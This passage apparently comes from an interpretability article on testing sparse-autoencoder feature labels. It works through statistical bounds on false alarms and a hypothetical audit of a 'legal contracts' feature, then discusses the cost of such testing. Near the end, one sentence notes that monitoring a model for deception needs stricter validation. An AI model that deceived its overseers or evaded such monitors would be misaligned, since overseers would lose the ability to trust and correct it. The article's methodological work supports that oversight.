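Suppose a feature stays silent on every near-miss in a test. If its true false-alarm rate on such inputs is *p*, the chance of this happening with *n* independent near-misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Near-misses, all silent | False-alarm rate could still be |
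|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A feature that does not fire on any of twenty near-misses could still produce many false alarms. For example, if it fired on every contract and 14% of statutes, and statutes were ten times as common as contracts, it would fire on 14 statutes for every ten contracts.

The bound assumes independent inputs, and twenty edits of the same sentence may provide little more evidence than one. It also covers only the kind of near-miss that the researcher sampled, so if a feature stays inactive on 300 statutes, that doesn't show whether it would activate on technical standards.

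### An audit of "legal contracts"

In a hypothetical case, a feature's 20 strongest examples all come from contracts, so a language model labels it "legal contracts". Before looking at any more activations, the researcher defines a contract as any text that sets out terms binding two or more parties, which includes agreements in plain English but excludes statutes. The feature counts as firing on a passage if its activation on any token exceeds 5% of its maximum.

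The researcher lists four rival explanations: legal documents of any kind, the style of legal drafting, the topic of contracts, and particular words such as "hereinafter" and "indemnify". The test inputs include contracts and recipes, each in both legal and plain style, following the earlier "don't stop" design. They also include near-misses for the rival explanations. A recipe in legal style might read "The cook shall, prior to the addition of the flour, sift the same." There are 60 passages of each kind.

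| Passage | "Legal contracts" predicts | Fired (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, legal style | fires | 57 |
| Contract, plain English | fires | 6 |
| Recipe, legal style | silent | 51 |
| Recipe, plain English | silent | 0 |
| Plain recipe with "hereinafter" or "indemnify" added | silent | 3 |
| Statute | silent | 54 |
| News report about a contract dispute | silent | 0 |

Legal style raises the firing rate by 85 percentage points for both contracts and recipes, while being a contract adds only 10. The recipes rule out the label "legal documents", the news reports rule out the topic, and the added words have little effect on their own. The researcher therefore changes the label to "the style of legal drafting".

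These results suggested the new label, so they can't also confirm it. The researcher fixes the wording and the threshold, then collects passages from a different country's documents. People who haven't seen any activations choose or write the passages. The new label also needs new near-misses, so the set includes academic articles, which are formal but not legal, and technical standards, which also use "shall" and numbered clauses.

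| Passage | New label predicts | Fired (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, legal style | fires | 92 |
| Statute | fires | 88 |
| Recipe, legal style | fires | 81 |
| Contract, plain English | silent | 7 |
| Technical standard | silent | 14 |
| Academic article | silent | 0 |

The new label is right for 540 of the 600 passages, or 90%. The other controls help to interpret that figure:

- **Label.** "Legal contracts" is right for only 53% of the same passages, and "statutes", a neighbouring feature's label, for 66%.
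- **Unit.** The researcher tests the new label on 20 other features that fire about as often. It is right for at most 58% of passages.
- **Model.** In an autoencoder trained on a randomised copy of the network, the feature that best picked out contracts in the first collection fires on 70 of the 100 new contracts but only 4 of the legal-style recipes. It mostly detects "hereinafter".
- **Judge.** A language model that sees the passages but no label guesses correctly 52% of the time. In a draft of the test it had managed 70%, because the legal passages were longer, so the researcher cut all the passages to the same length.

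The false-alarm rate could still be 3% for academic articles and 21% for technical standards. The combined rate would be 7%, which would hide the high rate for standards.

Because the researcher chose how many passages of each kind to include, these counts don't measure how often the label fits in ordinary use. To estimate that, the researcher draws 50 of the feature's firings at random from the second collection. Of these, 41 (82%) are in legal style, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

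The results would justify saying that the feature fires on most English text written in a legal drafting style, whatever the subject, and on some technical standards, but usually not on contracts in plain English. A careful report would also give the threshold and describe the two collections. It would make no claim about other languages or, since the audit included no interventions, about whether the model uses the feature when it writes contracts.

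### Cost, and when less will do

Writing the audit's 1,020 passages by hand would take one person about a week, going by Gardner and colleagues' estimate for hand-written items. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take one person more than 300 years. The work would take far less time if language models wrote most of the passages and people only checked them.

Many of the other controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffled labels and random rotations of a layer need no retraining. It also notes that 20 shuffles are enough to make a *p*-value below 0.05 possible, since the smallest possible value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1). Random dictionaries take more compute: each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. However, one set of baselines can be used for every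 label in the dictionary.

How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. A researcher looking for features to steer can start from rough labels, because the steering experiment will expose many of the bad ones. Shen used feature names as evidence to predict clinical trial outcomes, so it made sense to check each name and discard the 84% that failed. Monitoring a model for deception requires much more testing, including near-misses from the kind of text the monitor will run on and a bound on false alarms low enough for the volume of traffic.

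If nobody has run these tests, the label can still be accurate if it is worded as a weaker claim. For example, "Strongest examples come from contracts" was true of the invented feature before the audit began.
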